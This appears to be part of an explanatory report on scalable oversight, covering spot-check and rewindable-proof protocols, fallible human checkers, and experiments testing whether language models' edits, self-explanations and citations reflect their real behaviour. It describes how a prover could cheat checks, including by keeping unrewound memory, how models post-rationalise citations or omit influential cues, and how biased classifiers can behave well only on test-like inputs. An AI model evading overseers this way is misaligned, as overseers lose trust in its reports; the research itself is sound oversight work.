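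### Random checks on a single prover

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the debater Bob works out how sensitive the argument is and then picks a subclaim at random, so he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. For a simple majority vote, the overseer could do this without Bob, and would not have to assume that one of two debaters is truthful.

Random checks work well only if the errors are widespread. Suppose an answer has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. If the overseer draws requirements at random and may draw the same one twice, it takes 59 draws to find the broken one with 95% probability, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Reading all 20 would be quicker and certain to find it. If the answer breaks a tenth of its requirements, 29 draws are enough to find a broken one with the same probability, however many requirements there are. The 299-run test of a decision rule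 uses the same calculation with a lower failure rate.

In principle, a single prover can do as much as two debaters. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. But the proof requires the verifier to know how every step of the computation works. Nobody can specify human judgment step by step, so the theorem doesn't cover a computation that repeatedly consults human judgment as an oracle. Chen and colleagues looked for single-prover methods that relativize, meaning that they work with every possible oracle.

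No such method can work for every computation. If the result depends on every one of a million human judgments being right, a cheating prover has to falsify only one, and the overseer would have to check them all. So Chen and colleagues restricted themselves to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the share is a tenth, a prover with a wrong result must have falsified more than a tenth of the answers, and 29 random checks will probably find one. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can overturn is unreliable. They suggest making a task robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority view.

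Repetition doesn't always help. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose there are 100 passages, five experts judge each one, and the majority decides. If one passage is bad and all five experts would reject it, a prover can hide this by misreporting three of the 500 verdicts. Finding at least one of the three with 95% probability takes 316 random checks, even if the overseer never checks the same verdict twice, whereas reading the whole contract once takes 100 judgments. Repetition protects the result against stray mistakes by the experts, but a single bad passage is still hard to find. The same is true of a loan application that breaks one clause of the bank's policy. Debate takes far fewer judgments for claims of this kind, provided that the opponent is truthful and can find the flaw, because the judge then has to check only the passage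 the opponent points to.

### Saving and restoring the prover

Spot checks also require the prover to fix its answers before it learns which ones the overseer will check. Suppose a prover reports the result of a calculation based on 10,000 human judgments. The overseer checks whether the calculation is correct given the prover's list of judgments, and whether the list matches what people said. A prover that hadn't committed to one list could use a false list for the first check and the true one for the second.

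Chen and colleagues make the prover commit by sending checksums, which are short summaries that it couldn't easily match with a different list later. But the overseer's work then still depends on the size of the computation, unless the method also relies on cryptography. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, found a cheaper way that makes use of a special feature of AI models. Whoever controls the machine can save the state of a model and restore it later, and the model then has no trace of what happened in between. Their method, a rewindable proof, works roughly like this:

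1. The overseer reads the description of the computation once and stores a processed version of it for later use.
2. The prover runs the computation and records every intermediate value, including each answer from the oracle. It encodes this transcript in such a way that any two different transcripts would differ in many places, and it keeps the result on its own machine.
3. The overseer saves the prover's state.
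4. The overseer asks for one entry of the encoded transcript, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Each reply depends only on the saved state and on that one question.
5. The overseer uses some of the entries to test whether the transcript is a correct run of the computation with the claimed result. Others reveal what the prover recorded for a random sample of oracle questions, and the overseer puts those questions to the real oracle.
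6. The overseer restores the prover to its initial state and repeats the procedure with new random choices.

In the full protocol, the prover fixes several encoded strings one after another, and the overseer saves its state after each. One pass accepts a wrong result with probability at most 1/3, so five passes reduce the risk to at most 1 in 243. If a wrong result requires more than a tenth of the oracle's answers to be false, each pass takes 18 oracle queries, so five passes take 90.

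Restoring the state in step 4 serves as a commitment. Once the overseer has saved the state, the prover's reply to every possible question is fixed, as if it had handed over the whole transcript. The overseer therefore gets the benefit of a very long document while reading only a few entries. The method also needs no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions that AI is subjecting to growing scrutiny.

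The guarantee fails if the prover can keep any memory that the overseer doesn't rewind. A model that can write to a file on another server could record each question and adapt its later replies. The overseer must therefore control the whole machine and everything it can reach. A customer who uses a hosted model can only resend the same conversation with a different last question, and has to trust that the provider hasn't changed the weights and that the model stores nothing elsewhere.

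The first step, processing the description, takes time roughly in proportion to the size of the whole computation. After that, the work for each new input depends on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is, but hardly on the computation's size. The method is therefore much more useful for checking the same computation on many inputs than for checking the answer to a single question.

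Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six of the image's pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran this classifier on many random choices of six pixels and reported whether a majority of the guesses matched a proposed digit. The number of guesses ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million). At every size, the overseer needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, with a risk of error of about one in a trillion. At the largest size, the computation itself makes 840,000 times as many queries as the overseer.

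The figure of 76 follows from the probability that random checks miss every falsified guess. In a typical image, a cheating prover would have had to falsify about 31% of the guesses to change the result, and 0.69^77 is less than one in two trillion. The test also measured the overseer's total time. For small computations, direct computation was thousands of times faster than checking the proof. Checking became faster at about seven million oracle queries, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time, 1.9 milliseconds compared with about 16. Each oracle answer in this test was just an entry in a table, so with a slow oracle, checking would become faster at far fewer queries. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

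The task was easy for the method. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the result was fairly robust, and the computation was so regular that the overseer could skip the preprocessing. They also point out that the overseer could have estimated a majority without a prover by sampling about 76 guesses directly. Rewinding is useful for computations that do something more complicated with the oracle's answers, or that choose later questions based on earlier answers, but the experiment included neither kind. It also did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although each restoration of a large language model means copying a lot of data.

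### Overseers who make mistakes

All these protocols assume that the overseer carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption. In its main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker, and draws one at random. The model has to cite the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15, the check fails and the organiser rejects the schedule.

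Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and let c be the probability that the organiser does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every mistake lets the false claim through, so it passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser accepts the schedule once enough checks have passed that the product of these probabilities is no higher than the risk he or she is willing to take. The bound holds even if the model adapts its replies to earlier questions.

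If a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of its requirements, q is 0.9. With c = 0.99, a bad schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 0.901, so its chance of passing 29 checks is still below 5%. The organiser's mistakes matter more for good schedules. The organiser rejects at the first failure, so misreading a single time can lead them to reject a schedule with no conflicts. If every mistake leads to a rejection, a good schedule passes 29 checks with a probability of 0.99^29, or about 75%. To raise this to 95%, the organiser could make only about one mistake in 566 checks.

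If the organiser's mistakes were independent, repeating every failed check would raise a good schedule's chance of passing to about 99.7%, because it would fail only if the organiser misread the same entry twice. The organiser would also miss a broken requirement slightly more often, and would therefore need 30 checks instead of 29. But independence is a strong assumption. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could give accurate replies in a form that is hard to check, and the same confusing table might well mislead the organiser twice.

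When a single flaw would make a claim false, it is better to make each check easier, for example by displaying the two records side by side, than to add more checks. Suppose a bad schedule might break only one of its 100 requirements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who is right 90% of the time needs more than 300 passed checks. Even an organiser who is right 99% of the time needs 302, and a good schedule is guaranteed only about a 5% chance of passing them all. Checking each requirement once would give it about a 37% chance.

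Several small checks can still catch wrong answers more reliably than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The reviewer can redo the full multiplication or use Freivalds' test, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. Each round of the test takes far less arithmetic and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass with a probability of up to 6.2%. Five rounds of Freivalds' test with the same total effort reduce this to 3.3%, and a correct product passes all five at least 91% of the time.

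The result depends on how hard the full multiplication is for a person. If Zhang and colleagues halve the mental load they assume for it, the full check has a risk of 3.4% and accepts a correct product 96.6% of the time, so it also meets both of their targets. These loads and reliabilities are illustrative, and they have not yet measured them in people.

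## Edits, rules and citations tested by re-running the model

Researchers have tested the edits, rules and citations of actual language models, mostly by re-running the models on changed inputs.

### Valid edits and minimal edits

To check whether an edit is minimal, researchers need the model's answer to every smaller edit. Mayne and colleagues therefore chose three tasks small enough to run each model on every possible input. In the income task, the model uses a person's age and level of education to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible inputs, which would cost less than $3 at 0.15 cents a run. The second task has 1,600 houses, and the model uses floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether the price is above $1.5 million. The third has 1,936 patients, and the model predicts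 heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

The researchers tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model made a prediction for an input, then edited the input to try to reverse its prediction. The researchers used the full table of the model's answers, collected in fresh contexts, to check whether the edit was valid and to find the nearest valid edit. They measured the distance between two inputs as the average difference across their features, as a fraction of each feature's range. An edit 0.16 further away than the nearest valid one has overshot by an average of 16% of a feature's range.

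When the prompt just asked for an edit, almost all edits were valid, averaging 97% on the income task. But across all models and tasks, only 2.9% matched a smallest valid edit. All of o3's edits were valid, but they overshot by an average of 16% on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the data, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

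In a separate test, Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest edit that would work and explained how to measure distance. Average validity on the income task fell to 36%. About 40% of o3's edits were now valid, and those overshot by only 1% or 2%. The share of edits that matched a smallest valid one rose to 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any task. The researchers found the same trade-off between validity and minimality when they tried 20 wordings of each request on Llama 3.3 70B and when they used three other measures of distance.

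Unstable answers don't explain the failures. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the income question, and 91.4% of Llama's invalid edits stayed invalid under all of them. Weak arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failures either. The three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time when asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, although the other four models were right 58% to 72% of the time.

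A more likely cause is that models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model calculated distances well but treated the classifier as a separate system it couldn't test. A prompt that told it to predict its own answer to each candidate raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

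### Why one run favours extreme edits

One run shows only whether an edit crosses the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different answers. The largest house in the data is a safe choice because it lies as far beyond that line as possible. A model can propose it for every cheap house, even if it can't identify where the line is. When the edit passes, the overseer learns only that the model predicts a price above $1.5 million for a huge house, which was easy to guess without the test.

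A minimal edit is much more informative than an extreme one, but a slight misjudgment makes it invalid. An overseer who graded o3 by the share of valid edits would give it 100% for the extreme edits and about 40% for the minimal ones. Training on that grade would make the explanations worse.

A second run mostly solves this problem. Suppose the bank's model rejects an applicant with an income of $20,000, with the explanation that it would have approved an income of $120,000. If a higher income never hurts an application, an approval at $120,000 shows only that the threshold is between $20,000 and $120,000. If the explanation gives $61,000 instead, the overseer can run the model at $61,000 and at $60,000. If the model approves the first and rejects the second, the threshold is between them. The overseer could also find the threshold without an explanation by repeatedly testing the middle of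 the remaining range, which takes seven runs for 100 possible values.

### Edits to text

A text has too many possible edits for anyone to find the smallest one that works, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original wording an edit keeps. This measure shows whether the edit is small, but not whether a smaller one would also have worked. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The two tasks were to decide whether a film review is positive and whether a statement follows from a paragraph.

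Larger models produced valid edits far more often. On film reviews, the share of valid edits, averaged over three prompts, rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Across all settings, the share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In larger models, a larger share of the changes were also to words that people had marked as evidence for the answer.

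Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits. The two results are compatible because most of the gain from size came among small models, and the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters. With the basic prompt, Qwen's validity on film reviews rose from 92% at 32 billion parameters to 94% at 72 billion, and on the other task it fell by one percentage point. Mayne and colleagues also used a stricter standard, since they knew the smallest valid edit.

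Even a fairly small edit to a text can be uninformative. In one example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience. The edited version calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The edit changes the model's answer but replaces every judgment in the sentence, so the overseer doesn't learn whether replacing "dull" alone would have been enough.

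One of the three prompts told the model to list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. This prompt gave the edits closest to the original in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the edits that best matched the human evidence in 15 as well. Its effect on validity was mixed. Compared with the basic prompt, validity rose in 11 combinations and fell in nine, including a drop from 94% to 83% for the largest Qwen model on film reviews. An overseer who judged these edits by reading them would probably overrate them.

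### Training models to report the effect of a cue

Mayne and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behaviour badly because ordinary training never rewards it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make such predictions. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and ran Qwen3-8B on each question with and without the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what, using the paired runs to determine the correct replies.

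On new questions, the trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time and the untrained model 8.9%. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint changed the answer in about half. Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict Qwen's answers, and it was exactly right 58.1% of the time. They take the gap between Llama and the trained copy as evidence that a model has some access to its own workings that another model lacks.

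A reply of this kind amounts to a small decision rule, such as "with the hint the answer is A, and without it the answer is C". It doesn't explain why the question itself leads to C. The overseer also has to suspect the hint before asking about it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models on a wider range of edits and describes hint tests as narrow because they involve one known cue and one predefined behaviour.

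With training, the developer does the pairs of runs in advance, so the overseer can later ask the model about a hint without removing it. But about one reply in six is wrong, and Li and colleagues say that people must always validate such reports with more rigorous methods in high-stakes settings. For a single hint, that validation takes only one extra run.

The trained copy in this experiment describes the original model, whose behaviour may differ from its own. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain itself, using fixed explanations of its earlier answers, and penalised it for changing how it answered ordinary questions. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments of people's conduct in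 Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals of requests.

Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. A developer may therefore be able to reuse explanation data after a small model update, but would need to re-run the model to confirm that the explanations still fit.

Answering a direct question about a cue is also easier than mentioning the cue unprompted. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether the explanations mentioned them. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model, asked why, answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the story instead says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, but not if its answer stays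 the same.

Cheah and colleagues first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to state whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this fairly well, with a correlation of up to 0.66 between their statements and the truth, but their explanations still rarely mentioned the insertions that had changed their answers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for mentioning an insertion exactly when it changed the answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. A model can't achieve this by mentioning every insertion or none, because either would give a correlation of zero.

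The skill transferred well to new sets of questions but poorly to other kinds of cue. Llama trained on neutral words improved somewhat on phrases that bias the model towards a user's view. Training Llama on the biasing phrases did not help with neutral words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. So an overseer can't assume that a model trained to disclose one kind of influence will disclose another, such as an applicant's religion.

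### Compact rules recovered from classifiers

Researchers can also derive a rule from the model's internal states instead of asking the model for one. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with 0.8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one yes/no task such as detecting spam. As a model reads a text, J-Miner translates the model's internal activity into words from its vocabulary, such as "click" and "cash" for spam. It keeps the words that best distinguish texts the model labels yes from texts it labels no, and fits a points system in which each active word raises or lowers a score.

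With a single word, the rules agreed with the classifiers on an average of 76.7% of new texts. With 16 words, they agreed on 88.8%. The comparison rules in this table use 16 words that count only if they literally appear in the text:

| Task | Agreement of J-Miner's rule | Agreement of the literal-word rule | Random texts until J-Miner's rule first disagrees, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 98.3% | 92.3% | 59 |
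| Formality | 95.3% | 78.7% | 21 |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 61.0% | 11 |
| Long film reviews | 89.5% | 69.8% | 10 |
| Sentiment | 84.3% | 62.3% | 6 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 66.3% | 4 |

None of these rules always holds, and nearly all of them would fail the 299-run test. They are better understood as summaries with a known error rate, which may be enough for an overseer who wants a general idea of what a spam filter responds to. For sarcasm, the summary is wrong on about one text in four.

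The rules also miss much of what is peculiar to each classifier. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the rules matched 66.2% of their decisions, while half would match by chance. Gao and colleagues then kept the same words but fitted the points to the correct answers instead of the classifiers' decisions. Agreement with the classifiers barely changed, at 88.7%, and the new rules still matched 63.7% of the errors. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from the rules and the classifiers both usually being right. For an auditor looking for a classifier's mistakes, agreement on errors matters more than overall agreement.

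The words in the rules can also mislead a reader. On average, the word named in a rule appeared in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where J-Miner registered it. In the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", J-Miner registered "amazing" at "soooo". A person therefore can't apply the rules just by reading the text, and needs access to the classifier's internal states.

Gao and colleagues did find a link between these words and the classifier's behaviour. When they deleted the part of a text where the most influential word had registered, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than after random deletions.

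They also trained a small separate model to predict the 16 words from the text, so that the rule could run without the classifier. One version agreed with the classifiers 93.3% of the time and another 91.1%, but the first was worse at predicting which words the classifiers had registered. So a rule can predict decisions better while being less accurate about the evidence behind them.

An overseer also needs to test a rule on inputs that played no part in producing it. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) studied models that learned decision rules from past records. Two calls to a frontier model with identical input gave the same answers on the test items, but the rules the model stated differed on 450 valid inputs. Two smaller models each expressed a rule as changes to a network's weights, and both left out the same condition. Their rules fitted every record but gave 1,575 wrong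 answers across the full set of inputs.

### Support and reliance in citations

An overseer can check a citation for support, meaning whether the source backs the claim, and separately for reliance, meaning whether the model used the source to produce the claim. If the bank's model cites page 3 of the credit report for a missed payment, the overseer can check support by reading the page, but has to change the page and run the model again to check reliance.

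*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model may read "Berlin" in a document and cite it, or it may already know the answer and look for a document that agrees to cite. The finished answer is the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation and found it in up to 57% of the citations they tested.

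An overseer who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital has less need to check that the model relied on the cited document, because the document supports the claim either way. Reliance matters more when the documents are supposed to limit what the model may use. For example, a bank might require decisions based only on this year's credit report, but a model that relied on something else could still cite the report correctly.

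### ContextCite's random deletions

One way to measure reliance is to delete a source and see how much less likely the claim becomes. For an article with 98 sentences, deleting each sentence separately takes 98 runs in addition to the original. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to use fewer:

1. Split the article into sentences.
2. Create random versions of the article, keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability.
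3. Run the model on each version and record the probability p that it gives to the original claim. The model doesn't have to write a new answer.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit the formula log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈, where vᵢ is 1 if a version keeps sentence i and 0 if it doesn't.

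The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. A large positive weight means the model is much more likely to generate the claim when its input includes that sentence.

In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 random versions for 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, because many sets of weights would fit equally well. They therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which they found to be common. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of the effects of deleting each one.

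Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with question-answering and summarisation tasks. Even with only 32 runs, deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally reduced the probability of the claim at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods. ContextCite can also help check whether an answer is right, since Llama judged the accuracy of its own answers better when given only the highest-ranked sentences than when given the full text. In tests where an attacker hid an instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

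### Redundant sources and memorised facts

These tests measure how much a sentence contributes to a claim, but they don't show whether a deletion method can distinguish a fact the model read from one it remembered. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this by creating claims whose origin they could determine.

In one study, researchers gave a model a question and five passages, and picked a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They then replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it reported the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original. Across six models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest.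 In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for other claims.

Abbas and colleagues then tested how well other methods could identify the claims from memory. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time, scored between 0.541 and 0.667 depending on the model. ContextCite, which they tried on only one model, scored 0.507, no better than guessing.

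Redundant sources are one reason for these low scores. Suppose two passages both give the year 1969, and the model would repeat it after reading either one. Deleting just one passage doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out scores both at zero even though the model relied on them.

Random deletions partly solve this, because a quarter of the versions lack both passages. The claim always survives when the first passage is kept, but only half the time when it is deleted, because the second passage is also deleted in half of those versions. The fitted weight for each passage is therefore half the full effect. If k passages contain the year, each weight is 1/2^(k−1) of the full effect, or a sixteenth when all five do. LASSO may reduce such a small weight to zero.

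A deeper problem is that deletion measures whether the model needed a passage, which can differ from whether it used the passage. If the model has memorised that the year is 1969, it may still give that answer when every passage is deleted. All the deletion scores will then be close to zero, even if the model took the year from a passage this time.

Probabilities close to 1 can also hide a model's reliance on a cue. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. In one example, two cues support the same answer, and removing one lowers the log-odds sharply, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In tests with planted rules, log-odds were better than probabilities at revealing that either of two cues was enough, but worse at revealing that both were necessary.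 On natural text, log-odds had no consistent benefit.

The best method Abbas and colleagues tried compares the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages. Its average AUROC was 0.79, but it too mostly detects whether the model can produce the value without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 claims, and for 191 of those it still followed the edited passages. At best, the method's warnings were right only 45% of the time. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed claim, an overseer would do better to ignore the warnings.

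Checking support with a standard program that judges whether a text implies a claim didn't identify the claims from memory either. The program scored between 0.452 and 0.553. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory can choose a citation that agrees with its answer. That would defeat even a perfect support check in ordinary use. In this experiment, however, the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory. A good support check should have detected that, so part of the failure was due to the program.

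For a single claim, replacing the value is a better check than deleting it, and it needs only one extra run. The edited passages conflict with the model's memory, so the answer depends on which of the two the model uses. This works even if all five passages contain the value, but the overseer has to replace every copy, including those in titles. In an early version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues left the titles unchanged, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the right year. Correcting this roughly halved the measured share of claims that came from memory.

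The check also needs a value that someone can replace. Around 70% of the short factual answers contained one, but only 16.5% of the long explanations did. In roughly a fifth of the cases with a suitable value, the model gave neither the original value nor the false one, so the result was unclear.

### Limits of the re-run

An edit can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the edit's content. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can react to small changes in spacing, capital letters or punctuation, and that removing a comma can be enough to change an answer. An overseer can measure this effect by making edits that shouldn't matter. If removing a comma changes 4% of a model's answers and removing a cited sentence changes 6%, most of the changes after the second edit may have nothing to do with the sentence's content. Repeating the original input doesn't reveal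 this problem, because the model may answer each version consistently.

The rest of the prompt has to stay the same too. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that asking for an explanation along with the answer can affect the answer. Delaunay found that some models changed their answers when he asked two questions in the same request instead of separately. Combining questions saves runs, but the overseer may then be testing behaviour that differs from what the bank sees in daily use.

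Edits can also produce inputs unlike anything the model normally receives. Deleting words may leave broken sentences, and a model may refuse to answer or rely on what it learned in training instead of the text. Some models still report a positive or negative sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. This suggests that an explanation based on those words was wrong, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a natural review that lacked them. Inserting a placeholder such as "[MASK]" keeps the other words in position, but many models weren't trained on text containing that symbol.

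Replacing a value with another plausible one avoids broken sentences, but the result depends on how plausible the new value is. When Abbas and colleagues moved a year by two to five years, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims appeared to come from memory, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that normally relies on its sources may reject an absurd date, and the test would then wrongly count the claim as coming from memory.

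Some models notice that something is wrong with the input. In 25.7% of the records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value, added the correct one and objected that the source seemed mistaken. No other model did so in more than 0.9%. An open objection is useful to an overseer, who would find it harder to deal with a model that noticed the edit, didn't mention it and behaved differently from usual.

Delaunay cites earlier work in which researchers built biased classifiers that behave well on inputs that look altered and keep their bias for real ones. This can mislead LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, because they test a classifier on many altered inputs that often look unnatural. A loan model could similarly ignore religion on forms that look like a test and use it on genuine applications. More runs on the same kind of altered form would then make the overseer more confident,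 wrongly, that the model ignores religion.

One defence is to use real inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes its changed inputs from existing rows in data tables instead of inserting random words or letting a model write them. The bank could look for past applications that are the same except for collateral, but it would find few exact pairs. If two applications also differ in income and length of employment, different decisions don't show that collateral was the reason.

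## Whether explanations predict the model's other behaviour

An overseer who reads an explanation of one decision often wants to know what the model will do in the next case. If the model rejected a loan application because of a missed payment, it should probably approve a similar applicant who always paid on time. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer make such predictions.

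To test whether an explanation predicts the model's other behaviour, researchers show an observer (a person or another model) a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the changed version, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the model on the changed version to see which predictions were right. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to either question, because the observer is predicting what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong.

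### Gain over the observer's own guess

Take again the observer who goes from 70 correct predictions out of 100 to 82, a gain of 12 points. A better observer who starts at 90 could gain at most 10, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example this is 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%. An observer who went from 90 right to 94 would also score 40%. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help overall, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse. The score is a net figure, so in the example the explanations may have corrected 15 predictions and spoiled three.

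The researchers measured this gain for 18 models from 2025, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Six of the seven tasks used records from public data tables, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. In these tasks, each original record differed from its changed version in one or two features. The seventh task used moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. Five models served as observers and predicted the answers to 7,000 pairs of inputs.

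Overall, every model's explanations helped predict its other behaviour. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 28.4%, so the score doesn't simply follow ability. Perhaps small models apply simpler rules, which are easier to put into words. The topic mattered more than the model. The average gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a score of −30.4%.

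In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the model's answer wrongly even though they had seen its explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, although the count includes cases in which the observers would have been wrong without the explanation too. On the income task, such cases were more common when the changed record differed in education, but not when it differed in race, sex or age.

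No explanation could let an observer predict every answer, because a model's answers vary between runs. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most frequent answer to every question would have scored 77.8%. The measured score was 35.6%, so variation between runs doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to assume, without an explanation, that a changed input meant a changed answer. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Almost any argument for the original answer might have had the same effect.

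In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. With these replacements, the normalised gain for the best models in each family was 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. This hardly matters to an overseer who only wants to predict the next decision, but the remaining gap of two to four points matters to someone who wants to know whether a model can report on itself. The paper takes that gap, which appeared in all five families, as evidence of self-knowledge.

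The gain also depends on the observer. With the same kind of explanation, the weakest of the five observers improved from 65.0% to 76.9% correct, a normalised gain of 34%, and the strongest improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%. A strong observer can work out more from the original answer alone, so the explanation adds less.

### Results on other tasks

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They changed the questions in ways drawn from pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. For example, they replaced "all" with "some", swapped a key term for a synonym or a broader term, reversed an assumption, or added a relevant fact. They also used changed versions written by language models.

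Explanations improved a weaker observer model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These gains are much larger than the 4 to 11 points in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but the baseline was different. The observers could decline to guess, and before seeing an explanation, the weaker one correctly predicted only 40.5% of the answers to questions with an added fact. Random guessing would do better on yes/no questions, which suggests that many of its errors were refusals to guess. Explanations may therefore have produced some of the gain just by making the observers more willing to answer.

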